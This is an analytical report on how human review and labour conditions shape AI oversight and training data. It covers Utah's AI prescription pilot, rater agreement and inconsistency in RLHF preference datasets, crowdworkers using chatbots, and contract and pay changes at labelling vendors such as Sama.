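For the first 100 patients in Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that they do this weekly, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's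 own description, reports a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes on. ABC News also reports that two doctors independently approve each of the first prescriptions.

Based on ABC News' figures, the number of routine reviews per prescription falls from two in the first stage to one in the second and 0.1 in the last. Nolla would therefore have to issue 20 times as many prescriptions in the last stage as in the first to need the same number of reviews. The last stage's 10% sample would also catch few individual mistakes. If 10 prescriptions in 1,000 were wrong, the sample would include one of them on average, and a doctor with a 50% catch rate would miss it half the time. The sample's main use is to show whether the system is getting worse.

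To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with its doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The agreement condition is fairly demanding, because if doctors agreed with only 90% of prescriptions overall, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 of them. But the doctors are judging prescriptions the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be automation bias. The safety condition is weaker, because no serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since they should cause serious harm much less often than that.

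Utah's agreement with the company lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the system (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Utah approved two other health pilots at about the same time, and all three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

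Oversight can last longer than planned. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that doctors were due to stop reviewing each decision after 250 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after its five-month results came out. The AI had generally agreed with the doctors, but the sample was small, the company's own doctors had supplied the data, and the state had begun an independent review.

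New products could also create new checking jobs, since each product would start under close supervision. But the Utah pilot is too optimistic a model for displaced office workers, because its reviewers are doctors and the state has to approve each reduction in checking. A company that uses people to check customer service chats can usually check fewer whenever it likes, and has good reason to once the errors they catch would cost it less than their wages.

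## Evidence from real feedback datasets and labelling operations

### How often raters agree

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of preference comparisons. Contractors who had produced none of the training data agreed on about 77%. The same year, Anthropic reported only about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the answers being compared came from much weaker models. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated method for producing preference data, reports human agreement of nearly 80%, above the 60% to 75% it gives for comparison. AI models doing the same task agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but they may have shared the same biases.

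An agreement rate of 73% has several possible explanations. If every pair has a correct answer and each rater picks it 84% of the time, with independent mistakes, two raters would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of pairs. The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but 16% of people preferred the less popular answer in each pair. It would also be 73% if everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and opinion was evenly split on the rest.

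Asking people to repeat their comparisons helps separate these explanations. A rater in this example would match her own earlier choice only 73% of the time if disagreement comes from random mistakes, but every time if it comes from settled differences in taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, included a small test of whether raters agree with themselves. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. They did so in 17 of the 29 cases where they had originally thought one answer only slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46. Raters could also answer "about the same", so some may have gone from a slight preference to none. Even so, they agreed with themselves less often than OpenAI's contractors had agreed with one another on a different task.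 Stable differences in taste between raters are therefore unlikely to explain all the disagreement in preference data.

Some pairs of answers divide people almost evenly. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because AI judges had disagreed about them. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from 100% down to 40%, the level six raters would produce if they split three against three. Because the pairs were selected this way, they don't show how common such splits are in ordinary work.

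### The same rater, a different score

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record preferences, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They searched two public datasets for raters who had scored similar material differently. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers during conversations. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people recruited through Prolific scored 150 requests to an AI model for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created this dataset for their paper *PluriHarms* and chose mostly borderline requests, so it should contain more disagreement than ordinary safety data.

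Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares meanings to find pairs of similar requests scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both rates probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs involved identical chatbot answers, and different answers to the same question can deserve different scores. A broader count of almost 44,000 PRISM pairs in the paper's appendix gives a rate of 55%, but it may include many more pairs with different answers.

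The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

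### Carelessness, unclear questions or no opinion

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 pairs by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
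| Confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people, scored 63 and 85 |

The 25 cases in the first row are 57% of the identical pairs with inconsistent scores, not of all labels. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the causes from the material and the scores, without asking the raters. They usually concluded that a rater had no opinion when they couldn't think of a plausible preference to explain the scores, but a careless click on a greeting would look the same.

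Each cause needs a different remedy. A careless rater may need a break, a lower quota or a better reason to concentrate. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer has to rewrite the question. Repeating items won't reveal this problem if each rater applies her own meaning consistently. If raters have no opinion, taking more care won't give them one, so the developer should drop the item or let them answer "no preference".

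Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the claim that raters were careless by noting that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the wording and type of content. This is reasonable evidence that carelessness isn't the only cause. But someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later, especially on something as dull as a greeting.

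Some disagreement seems to reflect honest differences between people. When Li and colleagues analysed the PluriHarms scores, features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation and raters' traits about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. This last result suggests that exposure doesn't always make raters more lenient, although these people were not professional moderators.

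### The 18.6% result

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent finding is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. For this result they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of randomly chosen sets of her scores. A ratio near 1 means her scores varied about as much within a theme as in a random selection.

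To see how much this mattered, they simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. The counts in the appendix suggest a smaller effect than the headline 18.6%. The majority judgement flipped on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These total 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may be the sum of the two.

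The ratio can also make careful judgement look like inconsistency. Suppose a dataset has two themes, children and money, each with five requests that range from harmless to dangerous. One rater judges by topic and scores every request about children 90 and every request about money 30. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0 and she looks perfectly consistent. Another rater judges by severity and scores the five requests in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Her ratio is slightly above 1, as if she had scored at random.

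This might partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a vendor could not use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters.

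A vendor could measure inconsistency more directly by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. A 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project. But 20 repeats give only a rough score, since a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%. The vendor could therefore find people who choose at random but could not reliably rank the others.

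### Paid by the hour or by the conversation

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of professional annotators on the same task in a year-long study at IBM. Both groups created difficult conversations with an AI model that answers from documents it looks up. For each turn, an annotator wrote a question, checked whether the documents were relevant, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. IBM paid its seven internal annotators by the hour. An outside company supplied 40 more, who earned a fee for each accepted conversation and might have to redo rejected ones without extra pay.

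| | Internal, hourly pay | External, pay per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per conversation (self-reported) | 60–75 | 30–45 |
| Turns per conversation | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Edited answers per conversation | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant documents used | 17.1 | 7.3 |
| Accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

The external company's checkers had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before IBM reviewed a sample of the rest. If the sample was typical, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. IBM also had a language model write some conversations, and reviewers accepted 72% of those, a slightly higher share than in the external annotators' sample. But the AI-written conversations drew on fewer documents.

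These results look like what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when an employer pays for quantity. A fee per conversation encourages short conversations, and the external annotators did write shorter ones. But they don't seem to have rushed each turn. The reported times work out to about 8 to 10 minutes per turn for the internal group and 7 to 11 for the external group. Measured per turn, the gap in editing also narrows, to 0.9 edited answers against 0.7.

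Training and feedback could explain much of the remaining difference. The two groups did similar work in the pilot, before IBM gave either of them feedback. Internal annotators averaged 3.7 turns and 1.5 edits per conversation, while external annotators averaged 4.0 turns and 1.1 edits. If the two pay schemes were already in place then, pay alone can't account for the gap that opened later. After the pilot, internal annotators had video meetings with the researchers and could get immediate answers, while external annotators received new instructions through an intermediary and could not contact the researchers directly. All seven internal annotators later described the steps of the task in the right order, but some external annotators did not, including three who had made more than 100 conversations.

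Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years of annotation experience, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three.

The internal annotators also reviewed both groups' conversations, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that these annotators may have preferred their own. Automatic checks only weakly support the annotators' decisions. The software had flagged at least one possible problem in 74% of the external conversations they rejected and in 60% of those they accepted, often after correcting them.

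The groups differed in so many ways that the study can't isolate the effect of pay. It is better evidence for giving annotators direct access to the people who set the task. A vendor that passes every question through a manager may lose that benefit even if it pays by the hour.

### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can also leave the judgement to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin looked for this in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). In July and August 2025, they gave Americans a survey about drones and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98% and earned the equivalent of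 $15 an hour, so a good record and fairly high pay did not prevent it.

Chatbot use was common before this. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used AI to write summaries, and a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using it.

Asking people not to use AI may help on some platforms. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a Prolific group that received this request, but they had flagged only four people in the original group, so the improvement could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copy and paste, but at least 27% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Some people may have stopped trying once they could no longer paste in an answer.

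For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot text. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used chatbots. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report it (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting chatbot text.

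The most common clues in that survey were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. Speed may be a poor guide, because the people Xu and Malkin flagged took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference could be chance. Answers to a question about the shape of a red ball were more revealing, with 80% of the flagged participants calling it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others wrote "round" or "circle". None of these clues is proof, yet 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected submissions they suspected, so some honest workers probably lost pay.

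All these estimates concern written answers. Chatbot use in preference comparisons would be harder to detect, because a rater could photograph two answers, ask a chatbot which is better and click its choice without pasting anything into the form. Browser agents, which can fill in the form themselves, were not widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data. When they later tested several, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

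Undetected chatbot use can make raters' work look better by raising their agreement rate. Suppose raters agree with one another, and with a popular chatbot, on 73% of comparisons. If 40% of them start copying the chatbot's choices, both members will be copying in 16% of rater pairs and will always agree, so overall agreement will rise to about 77%. The developer might mistake this for an improvement while paying people for AI labels that carry the chatbot's biases.

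### Rented accounts and spam

Developers may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. European accounts are valuable because people in poorer countries can use them to earn Western pay. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider contacted it. The main AI training companies ban account sales and say they have safeguards.

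Neither investigation measured what share of labels comes from rented accounts. In Xu and Malkin's baseline survey, 41% of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This could mean that a few people ran many accounts, but people in the same building or on the same network can also have similar addresses.

Labels from a rented account aren't necessarily bad. An engineer in Nairobi who uses a German account may be more competent than its owner. But the client can't judge her ability from the account's entry-test score, and the dataset will record her judgements as German. Account sharing also distorts the usual quality measures. If two people take turns on one account, they may look like one inconsistent rater. One person with five accounts will look like five raters who agree closely.

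Spam can get through even on projects meant for experts. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems, which was supposed to use specialists, with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Many of them were still paid. Hiring by credentials evidently didn't remove the need to check who was working and what they submitted.

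### When agreement becomes the target

Vendors and researchers often respond to unreliable raters by removing those who disagree with the rest. Munir and colleagues argue in *The Consensus Trap* that using agreement scores to measure quality encourages this, because the simplest way to raise the score is to remove dissenting people or labels.

Suppose five raters agree on 90 of 100 posts. The other ten contain a coded threat that only one rater, a Kenyan, recognises. Average agreement between pairs of raters is 96%. If the vendor removes the Kenyan rater, agreement rises to 100%, but the dataset no longer contains any sign that the ten posts might be dangerous.

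Several studies in the review suggest that such choices affect many labels. In one, changing the demographic mix of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. Another found that disagreement about hate speech reached 71% in conflict settings, where local experts had to discuss the context to settle cases. Munir and colleagues cite research in which 42% of experiments dropped small demographic groups while preparing their data. A dissenting rater may be careless or wrong, so a vendor should not keep every unusual label. It could ask her to explain a sample of her choices before deciding whether to keep her labels.

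Lack of suitable equipment can keep people out of labelling work. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tasks are designed for desktop computers. They also describe South Asian women who work in secret on cheap devices because their families disapprove. A rater who has to scroll between two long answers on a small screen might forget details of the first before finishing the second. Their findings on equipment include no error rates by device, so the size of this effect is unknown.

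Munir and colleagues found that datasets often leave out the discretionary decisions behind their labels, such as how workers handled borderline cases. If a dataset's publisher reports only the majority label, other researchers can't tell whether the raters agreed easily or whether someone removed the dissenters first.

### What public datasets leave out

Public preference data rarely include enough information to link labels to working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that researchers can usually see the prompt, the two answers and the choice. Timestamps are often available, but rater codes are less reliable. Time on task, breaks, workload, support and earlier exposure to disturbing content are usually missing. Pay and location are also rarely published, and without them nobody can check whether badly paid raters, or those in a particular country, make more mistakes.

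Timestamps and rater codes show roughly how long each person had been working and how quickly they made each choice, so researchers could check whether raters pick the longer or first answer more often late in a session. But a ten-minute gap between choices could mean careful thought, a lunch break or work on another platform.

Connecting conditions to quality would require these fields:

| Field | What it would help to test |
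|---|---|
| Anonymous codes for rater, office and vendor | Whether colleagues make the same mistakes |
| Region and languages | Whether local raters understand local material better |
| Pay scheme and real hourly earnings, including unpaid time | Whether low pay or piece rates go with more errors |
| Start and finish time of each item | Whether hurried choices are less accurate |
| Hours worked that day and time since the last break | Whether accuracy falls with fatigue |
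| Quotas, accuracy targets and penalties | Whether pressure changes how people choose |
| Version of the instructions and hours of training | Whether mistakes come from unclear or unfamiliar rules |
| Previous tasks, including disturbing material | Whether strain shifts preferences |
| Device and permitted AI tools | Whether equipment or chatbots affect the labels |
| Repeated items, independent expert labels and discarded labels | How accurate and consistent the work was before filtering |

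The accuracy measure in the last row is essential, because pay records are of little use without it. Vendors probably already hold many of the other fields for payroll and quality control. Publishing the full records could expose workers, since a small town, a pay rate and a shift time together might identify one person. Vendors could instead publish broad pay bands and give the detailed records only to outside researchers.

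Even complete records could be misleading. If a vendor gives its best-paid raters the hardest items, higher pay will appear to cause mistakes. Comparing the same raters' work on similar items before and after a change in their pay or quota would reduce this problem.

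## What happened when contracts, pay or staffing changed

Since 2022 companies have repeatedly ended contracts, replaced raters or changed pay. Comparing the labels produced before and after any of these changes could have shown how working conditions affect them. Reporters and researchers have documented much of what happened to the workers, but they rarely had access to the labels.

### Sama and Meta

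Meta hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 people worked on the project. Within two years, Sama's Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms, according to *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* (Criddle and Murgia, 2023). In January 2023 Sama told staff that it would give up moderation and do only labelling. It cut about 200 jobs, which left several people without work permits. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that Meta later told Kenya's High Court that Sama stopped moderating in March 2023.

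Another contractor, Majorel, took over the moderation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, former Sama moderators alleged in a lawsuit that Meta had told Majorel not to hire any of them. If that is true, Meta gave up several years of experience with East African posts, regardless of how well each person had moderated. Some of the same people later received the trauma diagnoses filed in court. These accounts don't show whether moderation got worse, because none includes an expert recheck of similar posts from before and after the transfer.

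Sama kept Meta's annotation work, which came to include video from Ray-Ban smart glasses. On 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that its annotators were seeing intimate footage of the wearers, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. HapaKenya reports that the footage showed bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography. It came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but one worker quoted by Fortune (2026) doubted that people filmed undressing knew they were being recorded, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

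Meta ended the contract less than two months later. On 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of them on Meta's project. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

Meta and Sama disagree about why Meta cancelled the contract. Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards", while Sama said it had received no notice of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleged that Meta was retaliating against workers who had spoken out. Meta had not responded to that allegation when The Next Web published *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*.

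The timing fits Wambalo's account, but it also fits others. Meta may have seen the disclosures as a breach of confidentiality, in which case both sides could be describing the same decision. HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from Nairobi because Kenya's data protection regulator had confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses. If Sama's audit scores held steady until the newspapers published, bad labelling would be an unlikely reason for ending the contract.

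WageIndicator reports that in the weeks after the notices, the Data Labelers Association met many workers who planned to join other platforms or, if they had come from abroad, to go home because they could no longer support themselves in Nairobi. Sama said in April that it would continue with annotation and model evaluation. By November it was winding down and liquidating its assets, which it blamed on lawsuits, according to Time (2026).

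The legal disputes have continued after the jobs ended. Fortune (2026) reports that in the United States, an amended complaint about the glasses now covers bystanders as well as buyers. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, Ngugi (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, is demanding compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing in Kenya. The group argues that workers have to pursue the contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. Sama's liquidation could make pursuing the contractor much harder. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs and has therefore effectively sided with Meta.

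### What a job at Sama was worth

The best evidence on the value of these jobs comes from a randomised trial, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021). It compared applicants who received training in digital work, applicants who received both the training and a referral for a job at Sama, and a control group. The 1,115 participants were all young people on low incomes, and those who received both training and a referral earned 37% more than the control group, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*.

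Vota (2026) points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that training without a referral had no effect on earnings or employment after two and a half years. This is a warning for governments that plan to retrain displaced workers for data work without securing the jobs first.

People who had left Sama still reported higher earnings at the end of the trial. That suggests the experience was useful elsewhere, although the people who left may have been the ones with the best prospects. They also left one at a time while Sama was hiring. Vota notes that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills start looking for work in the same month. Edwin Mwaura, the Kenyan labeller with eight years' experience, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies don't recognise the value of his work, so his only options are more jobs in labelling and AI.

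### Other withdrawals and dismissals

A platform can leave a country faster than an employer can. In March 2024 Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Kenya, the news site Rest of World reported. Sama had to follow the redundancy procedure in Kenya's Employment Act, but Remotasks treated its workers as independent contractors and could just switch off their accounts. WageIndicator listed Remotasks among the platforms active in Kenya in June 2026, so it may have reopened there.

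Scale later lost a major client. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company, and Google quickly said it would cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans and data from Meta. Google had provided about $150 million, or around 20%, of Scale's revenue. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors, Silva reports. Google's reported motive was unrelated to the quality of their work, so a rater could have done little to protect her job by working carefully.

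In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, dismissed about 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its annotation team. Business Insider reported that xAI was cutting generalist "AI tutors" and planned to expand its specialist team tenfold. Mint observed the same shift towards expertise in India, but here it happened inside a developer's own workforce. The change could improve labels on technical subjects, but xAI did not publish a comparison of the two groups' accuracy.

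The same month, the press reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose American raters helped improve Google's Gemini models and AI search results, had dismissed workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. Wired reported that more than 200 workers were dismissed and that documents suggested GlobalLogic was using raters' work to build a system that could replace them. GlobalLogic may therefore have made the cuts to retaliate, to automate the work, or both. The effect on Google's models is unknown and would be hard to isolate because Google changes its models and training data at the same time.

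### What experienced raters take with them

Sama's agents had an average tenure of 25 months in 2020, according to Vota. Suppose every rater at a vendor stays for 25 months, labels 75% of items correctly in the first two months, and 85% after that. If departures are spread evenly, 8% of the staff are beginners at any time and average accuracy is 84.2%. If a client moves the work to a new team of beginners, accuracy falls to 75% and the number of wrong labels rises by 58%.

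The loss is temporary, and over a full year the new team would average 83.3%. But the preference contract Lambert described lasts about six weeks, so the new team would finish it before anyone had reached 85%. Buyers also go through the less reliable early batches again each time they switch vendors.

Beginners may also learn more slowly when everyone is new. At an established vendor, a recruit can ask a colleague how the client wants a sarcastic threat or a half-hidden cyclist labelled. The written instructions may not cover these cases, even if the old team settled them with the client months before. If the new team settles them differently, the client's dataset will contain labels made under two sets of rules. A model trained on all of it might learn neither set properly, and anyone who didn't know the vendor had changed could mistake the difference for random disagreement among labellers.

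Replacing a team can also improve labels. Experienced raters may share habits that no longer match what the client wants, and moderators who have become numb to violence may let too much of it through. Newcomers would not have those biases, though they may bring others. A developer could keep some of the old team, have both teams label the same several hundred items, and ask experts to decide which team was right where they differed.

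Sudden dismissals also affect the raters who remain. A worker who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after speaking to journalists may hesitate to report a problem with the data, even internally. In the glasses case, the annotators had noticed that some people in the footage probably had no idea they were being recorded, which the client needed to know.

### Better pay and longer contracts

Karya, a non-profit based in Bengaluru, pays people in rural India to record and label data in Indian languages. In *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Profits* (2023), Time's Billy Perrigo reported that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and gave workers royalties when it resold their data. By then Karya had paid about $800,000 to some 30,000 people, an average of $27 each, or less than six hours' work at $5 an hour.

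Karya deliberately capped each person's earnings at about $1,500, roughly a year's average income in India, so that more people could benefit. The work is therefore a useful supplement for a farming family but can't replace a call-centre salary.

Before Karya became a separate organisation, Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues (2019) tested the quality of such work in *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*. People in India who were fairly new to digital devices typed out handwritten Hindi and Marathi words on cheap smartphones. They were 96.7% accurate, and the researchers calculated that a platform using such workers would perform about as well as a professional transcription firm. This is good evidence that people without office experience can do simple language work accurately, but the study didn't compare pay rates, so it doesn't show that high pay made them accurate.

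In Kenya, the outsourcing company CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. WageIndicator presents this as a sign of progress since the Data Labelers Association began drawing attention to workers' conditions, but doesn't say how long the earlier contracts lasted. Even three months would be long enough for the rater in the earlier example to make up for the time spent learning a client's instructions.

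Longer contracts can partly replace higher pay. In the efficiency-wage example where new jobs are scarce, a vendor has to pay $2.57 an hour to get careful work on three-month contracts, but only $1.91 on six-month contracts. CloudFactory could test this by randomly assigning similar teams to three- or six-month contracts, then comparing their accuracy and how many people leave early.

After Fairwork's first assessment, Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary and began counting all compulsory activities as working time. Fairwork assesses working conditions, so it did not test whether the labels became more accurate. Turnover would be easier to measure, but Meta withdrew only eight months after the August 2025 pay rise, and the mass redundancies would have hidden any improvement in how long people stayed.

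### What another two dollars an hour would cost

Labelling a preference dataset the size of Llama 2's takes about 140,000 hours at six minutes a comparison. Paying the raters $2 more an hour would cost $280,000 before overheads, and would raise the pay of someone earning $1.20 an hour by 167%.

Clients often pay much more for labelling than the workers receive. In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that, according to Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and the pay of quality analysts and team leaders. Sama ended the work early in 2022. Most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects and the others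 lost their jobs, according to Vota.

The table compares the $280,000 with other costs. The computing costs are estimates from the 2024 and 2025 editions of Stanford University's *AI Index Report*.

| Item | Total cost | $280,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' wages at $1.20 an hour | $168,000 | 167% |
| Vendor's bill at $12.50 an hour | $1.75 million | 16% |
| Computing to train the largest Llama 2 model (2023) | about $3.9 million | 7% |
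| Computing to train Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about $170 million | 0.2% |

The computing costs leave out researchers' salaries and failed experiments, so the pay rise would be an even smaller share of the cost of developing a model. But the vendor might add a percentage for payroll costs and profit. If it added 30%, the client's bill would rise by $364,000 rather than $280,000.

Raising pay from $12.50 to $14.50 an hour could pay for itself if it made labels more accurate. At the higher rate, the same budget buys 14% fewer labels. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at the lower rate. By Im and Li's formula for hard-to-separate answers, the smaller dataset would be just as useful if the share of wrong labels fell to about 17.7%.

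Ho and colleagues found a 6.5-point gain in a short proofreading experiment, so a fall of 2.3 percentage points seems possible on tasks where effort matters. But the calculation assumes random errors. If the raters lacked knowledge or shared a bias, the developer might do better to spend the $280,000 on experts or on raters from a different background.

### Why vendors may still not raise pay

A vendor would pay for higher wages, while the developer would get most of the benefit. For a rater who works 1,800 hours a year, $2 an hour comes to $3,600. Training a replacement for four weeks at $1.20 an hour costs about $216 in wages, or perhaps $650 with supervision. Even if higher pay prevented one departure every year, the vendor would save far less than it spent.

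A labelling company could charge the developer more for better labels, but the developer would have to notice that they were better. For preference comparisons, checking this takes a lot of expert relabelling, and a rival could promise the same quality at the old price. According to Vota, Samasource's clients told researchers in the 2010s that its social impact was "the cherry on top", which suggests that they bought mainly for other reasons. Donors had heavily subsidised Samasource for eight years.

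Clients can also choose among many vendors. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 data-work companies. One of them, TELUS, has warned investors that clients could push for lower prices. Annotation and moderation often run on thin margins and short contracts, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. A vendor that charges $12.50 an hour at a 10% margin keeps $1.25, so it could not absorb a $2 rise even by giving up all its profit.

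In 2023, Appen's American workers on a Google project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union. The following year Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its direct staff by at least 100. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. It is unclear whether the pay rise contributed to the decision, since Google may already have been planning to cut its suppliers. But a vendor deciding whether to raise pay has to consider that doing so might lose it a contract, and local competition for staff may not force it to raise pay if hundreds of redundant annotators are looking for work.

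A developer could remove much of this risk by setting a minimum wage in its contracts and paying every vendor enough to cover it. It could also introduce the rise gradually to test whether it works. Giving the extra $2 to a random half of the teams labelling a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost about $140,000 in wages. Experts who didn't know which teams had received the money could then compare the labels.
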